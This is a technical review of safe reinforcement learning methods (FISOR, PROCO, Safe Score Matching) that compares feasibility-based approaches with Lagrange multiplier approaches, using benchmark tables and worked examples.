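A robot that learns only from a fixed dataset must stay close to the recorded actions, as well as being safe and earning reward, because it cannot test other actions. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that training the critics, the policy and a multiplier together lets small errors spread among them. Their method, FISOR, trains its parts separately.

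FISOR first estimates the best achievable safety value, $V_h^*(s)$, which does not depend on the policy being trained. This requires minimizing $Q_h(s,a)$ over actions, but a critic may badly underestimate the risk of actions absent from the data. FISOR therefore fits $V_h$ to the values of $Q_h$ at recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared error that weights values below the estimate nine times as heavily as those above it.

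If half the recorded actions in a state have $Q_h=-1$ and half have $+1$, the fitted value is $-0.8$, close to the true minimum. If only a tenth have $Q_h=-1$, the fitted value is 0. If the share is even smaller, FISOR would classify the state as infeasible even though the data contain a safe action.

The policy then imitates each recorded action with a weight

$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1A_r(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s)\le0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)>0,\\ e^{-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

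Here $A_r=Q_r-V_r$ and $A_h=Q_h-V_h$ measure how an action's reward and risk compare with the value of the state, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight these differences get. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It can represent separate groups of good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a normal distribution fitted to both groups would centre on steering straight at the obstacle.

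Separating the parts can reduce the reward the agent earns, because the reward critic does not account for the constraint. Suppose a left turn leads to a reward of 10 that lies beyond a hazard, and a right turn leads safely to a reward of 5. Turning left is safe if the agent can stop before the hazard, so FISOR favours it. At the hazard, the weights then rule out the next step, and the agent earns nothing. A multiplier method evaluates the reward of its current policy, so it can learn that turning left now earns nothing.

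Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with BCQ-Lag, an offline method with a scalar multiplier, on 26 tasks. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Benchmark | Cost, BCQ-Lag | Cost, FISOR | Return, BCQ-Lag | Return, FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 11.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 10.63 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 7.48 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

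FISOR was safe in all 26 tasks and BCQ-Lag in none, but the two methods differ in much more than the multiplier. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a normal distribution, FISOR became unsafe in five of six tasks. It also became unsafe in five of the six when they removed the weights for infeasible states, so learning to recover from danger mattered too. They name limited data as a weakness.

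### Generating the missing violations

Datasets from dangerous tasks may contain no accidents, because operators stop a robot before it crashes. A method that learns from such data may then treat the last recorded states as safe, even though the robot was about to crash. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PROCO.

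In PROCO, a language model writes a cost function from a verbal description of the constraint, with instructions to be stricter than the description. PROCO accepts the function if the function flags every known unsafe example, of which there are at most 100, and a suitable share of the safe data. Otherwise, the language model tries again with feedback. PROCO also learns several models of the environment, simulates short futures from recorded states and keeps those that contain a violation. It trains a feasibility critic on these futures, using the most pessimistic model's prediction for each simulated step.

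The strictness compensates for errors in the learned models. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the critic's value for an infeasible state. If $h$ is $-1$ in safe states and $+1$ in unsafe ones, and a violation is certain $t$ steps ahead, the bound is

$$2\gamma^t-1-\gamma^t\,t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ depends on the model error. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is positive up to 16 steps ahead, so the critic is sure to recognise the danger only within that range. A stricter cost function brings the first flagged state closer, but it also shrinks the region where the agent may pursue reward.

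Xue and colleagues report safety improvements of over 400% on datasets without violations. Their baselines were imitation methods and the original versions of the offline algorithms to which they added PROCO. The result supports generating the missing costs, but a multiplier method could use the same costs, so it is not evidence against multipliers.

### Safe Score Matching

*Safe Score Matching* (SSM; Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a diffusion policy while the agent interacts with its environment. SSM changes the direction in which the policy moves noisy actions. It moves safe actions towards higher predicted reward in states that the safety critic classifies as feasible, and moves actions towards a lower worst violation in infeasible states.

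To test whether a state is feasible, SSM takes the lowest $Q_h$ among eight candidate actions: the policy's action and seven random variations of it. On a simulated quadrotor, increasing the number of candidates from eight to 32 reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 2.2% to zero, but raised the final tracking error from 0.32 to 0.45.

Li and colleagues compared SSM with RCRL, which uses a multiplier network. In two tasks with a speed limit, each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and each step over the limit added 1 to the episode's cost. The results are means and standard deviations over five training runs.

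| Task and method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah: SSM | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah: RCRL | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 |
| Swimmer: SSM | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| Swimmer: RCRL | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |

In two of the five HalfCheetah runs, RCRL's multiplier fell to about zero and the agent broke the limit at almost every step. The mean and standard deviation imply that the other three runs had almost no violations. This is the clearest published case of a multiplier network failing outright. Exact dual ascent would have raised the multiplier, because the safety value of a state in violation is positive. The cause must therefore be in the implementation or in approximation, such as a critic error or an output layer stuck near zero. Li and colleagues do not identify the cause. They had also retuned RCRL for 1 million training steps, a third of the length its original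 settings were designed for.

The multiplier network did better on the F16 task. RCRL and EFPPO came closest to SSM's stabilisation rate there, although both misjudged more unsafe starting states as safe.

Another experiment suggests that much of SSM's advantage comes from its diffusion policy. In a navigation task, Li and colleagues used a scalar multiplier and a cost limit of zero with two kinds of policy. The diffusion policy had a reward of 36.3 and a cost of 1.3, while the policy based on a normal distribution had a reward of 29.0 and a cost of 5.7. SSM had a reward of 36.1 and a cost of 1.0, so the scalar multiplier nearly matched it when both used diffusion.

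SSM's main weakness is its dependence on the safety critic. If the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$, every state that SSM wrongly treats as feasible has a true safety value between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Moving the threshold from 0 to $-\varepsilon$ would exclude these states, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the critic's error is hard to establish. They kept the threshold at 0 in their experiments.

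### Where a multiplier network still helps

A feasibility switch depends on the sign of the critic's estimate, so near the boundary a small error can change the agent's objective. A multiplier changes in proportion to the estimated violation. If the estimate alternates between $+0.01$ and $-0.01$, a switch alternates between ignoring reward and pursuing it, while a multiplier with a step size of 1 moves up and down by only 0.01. The multiplier therefore protects against fluctuating errors, but not against persistent ones, which accumulate in it. FPI's barrier also gives a graded penalty, but only inside the estimated feasible region.

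Multipliers also handle positive cost limits. The region-based methods rely on safe trajectories staying inside the feasible set, which is not guaranteed when the limit on expected cost is positive.

With several constraints, a multiplier network can have a separate output for each one, as SSAC's did for nearby vehicles. Methods without a multiplier usually combine the constraints by taking the largest violation. SSM's F16 task combines six this way, including altitude, pitch and roll rate. In a feasible state, this is as strict as enforcing each constraint separately, because the largest value is zero or less only if all of them are. In an infeasible state, the agent works only on the constraint with the largest scaled violation, so whether it corrects its altitude or its pitch first depends on the designer's choice of units. Separate multipliers also depend on units, but they keep every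 violated constraint in the objective and show which limits reduce the reward.
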